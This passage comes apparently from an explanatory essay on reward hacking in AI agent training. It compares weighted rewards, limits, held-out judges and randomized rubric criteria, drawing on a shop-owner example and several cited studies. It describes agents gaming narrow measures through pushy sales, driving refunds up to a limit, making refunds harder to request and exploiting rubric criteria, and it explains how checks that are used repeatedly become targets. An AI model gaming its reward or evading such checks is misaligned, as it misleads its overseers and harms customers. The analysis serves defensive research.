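| Broad measure alone, best bonus | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best mixture | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2/3 narrow and 1/3 broad | 0.67 | 0.44 |

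The last row shows that an owner who chose the weights before the assistant discovered ticket-splitting, and didn't change them afterward, would do worse than one who used only the broad measure.

The shop owner could mix rewards for the AI agent in the same way, giving 2/3 of the weight to the margin on handled orders and 1/3 to total profit. Detecting the earlier $200 improvement would then take about 1,085 shop-months per policy, compared with 112 for margin alone and 6,280 for profit alone.

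The mixture needs much less data than profit alone, but it gives only limited protection. The pushy sales policy described earlier added $100 to margin and reduced profit by $200, and under these weights the gain and the loss cancel out. Putting less weight on profit would make training favor the pushy policy, and putting more weight on it would require more data.

### Rewarding a narrow outcome within broad limits

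The owner could instead reward the agent only for margin, but set limits on refunds, complaints and lost profit. If the agent crosses a limit, the owner stops training and investigates. Unlike a weighted sum, this prevents the agent from making up for a large loss with a larger gain in margin. Cursor's developers did something similar when they monitored how often Composer edited code and intervened as the rate fell.

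Limits work best against large failures. Suppose 112 of the owner's shops use the newly trained agent and 112 similar shops use the old one. By the standard used earlier, the owner could reliably detect a loss of about $1,500 per shop after one month, or a loss of about $430 per shop per month after a year. The pushy policy costs each shop $200 a month, so it could continue for more than four years before the owner had enough data to detect it reliably.

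Limits on refunds or complaints are quicker to check, although each covers less. An agent may also use up whatever room a limit leaves. If 3% of orders normally end in refunds and the limit is 5%, training can strengthen sales tactics that push the rate almost to 5%. If crossing the limit reduces the agent's reward, the limit has become part of the reward, and the agent can benefit from making refunds harder to request.

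### Keeping the broad outcome out of training

A trainer can also use the narrow outcome for training and keep the broad one as a check. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with two judges. A cheap language model provided the rewards. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much scored answers to a separate set of questions.

On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they started to fall. Without the stronger judge, the trainers would have thought the model was still improving.

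A trainer can use such a check to detect gaming because the training never rewards a high score on it. The check also needs far less data than a reward, since it only has to evaluate a few versions of the agent. But it can miss a problem if it has the same flaws as the reward. In the work by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges favored different models depending on whether they used the rubric, so a stronger judge with the same rubric would have missed the decline in overall quality. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about long-horizon agents, whose training and evaluation may depend on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

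A check also becomes a target if the trainer keeps using it to make decisions. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested the terminal agent on Terminal-Bench every ten steps and reported the best result, at step 110. If all 11 versions had been equally good, and chance typically moved a score by one percentage point, the best would have looked about 1.6 points better than it was. This error is small compared with the total gain of 14.6 points, but it grows with the number of versions and the noise in the test. Gandhi and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the last three versions of each agent, whatever their scores.

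Frequent releases make it more likely that a harmful update will get through testing. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of tests before releasing it. Suppose 5% of harmful updates pass such a test, and a developer tries a new update every five hours, all of them harmful. After three days, or about 14 attempts, there is a 51% chance that at least one will have passed. Although the agent never trained on the test, the developer has selected for passing it. The same problem arises when a developer adjusts the reward after each failure until an update passes.

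### Hiding or varying the weights

The last approach is to make the reward hard to predict. Students who don't know what will be on an exam have a reason to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) applies this idea to a worker with two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier, and the employer wants a balance of both. The employer commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and the worker doesn't learn which one applies until the work is done. A risk-averse worker will then put some effort into both tasks.

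This makes the worker's pay riskier, so the employer has to pay more. Ederer and colleagues prove that a known formula is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the employer doesn't value balance enough, or if the worker isn't sufficiently averse to risk. The last condition applies to AI agents, since standard training doesn't make them averse to risk.

Suppose an agent has ten hours, and in each hour it can either answer 1.1 questions or check one product. A coin flip will decide whether the owner counts the answers or the checks.

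| How the agent spends its time | Score if questions count | Score if checks count | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on questions | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Five hours on each | 5.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 |

A cautious worker would divide the time, but training on the average favors spending all of it on questions. Keeping one set of weights secret wouldn't help for long either, because the agent learns from the scores they produce. The owner could encourage the agent to divide its time by rewarding the lower of the two scores. But if one measure is noisy, bad luck on it would often decide the reward.

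Still, varying the weights seems to help in practice. At each training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria and scored every answer to the same question on the rest. They prove that this leaves the average direction of training unchanged, apart from the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. Yet on science questions, their largest model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% with half of the criteria removed and 50.4% with all of them kept. On medical questions, the gain was only two points.

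Their intuition, which they haven't established, is that removing criteria adds the most noise to updates that depend on a single criterion, making it harder for the model to learn a trick aimed at that criterion. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, independently removing each copy half the time removes the requirement only a quarter of the time, so they also tried removing similar criteria together.

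Varying the criteria slowed the gaming but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peaks were close, at 67.5% and 69.8%. A trainer who used the stronger judge to decide when to stop would therefore have gained much less from varying the criteria than one who kept training.
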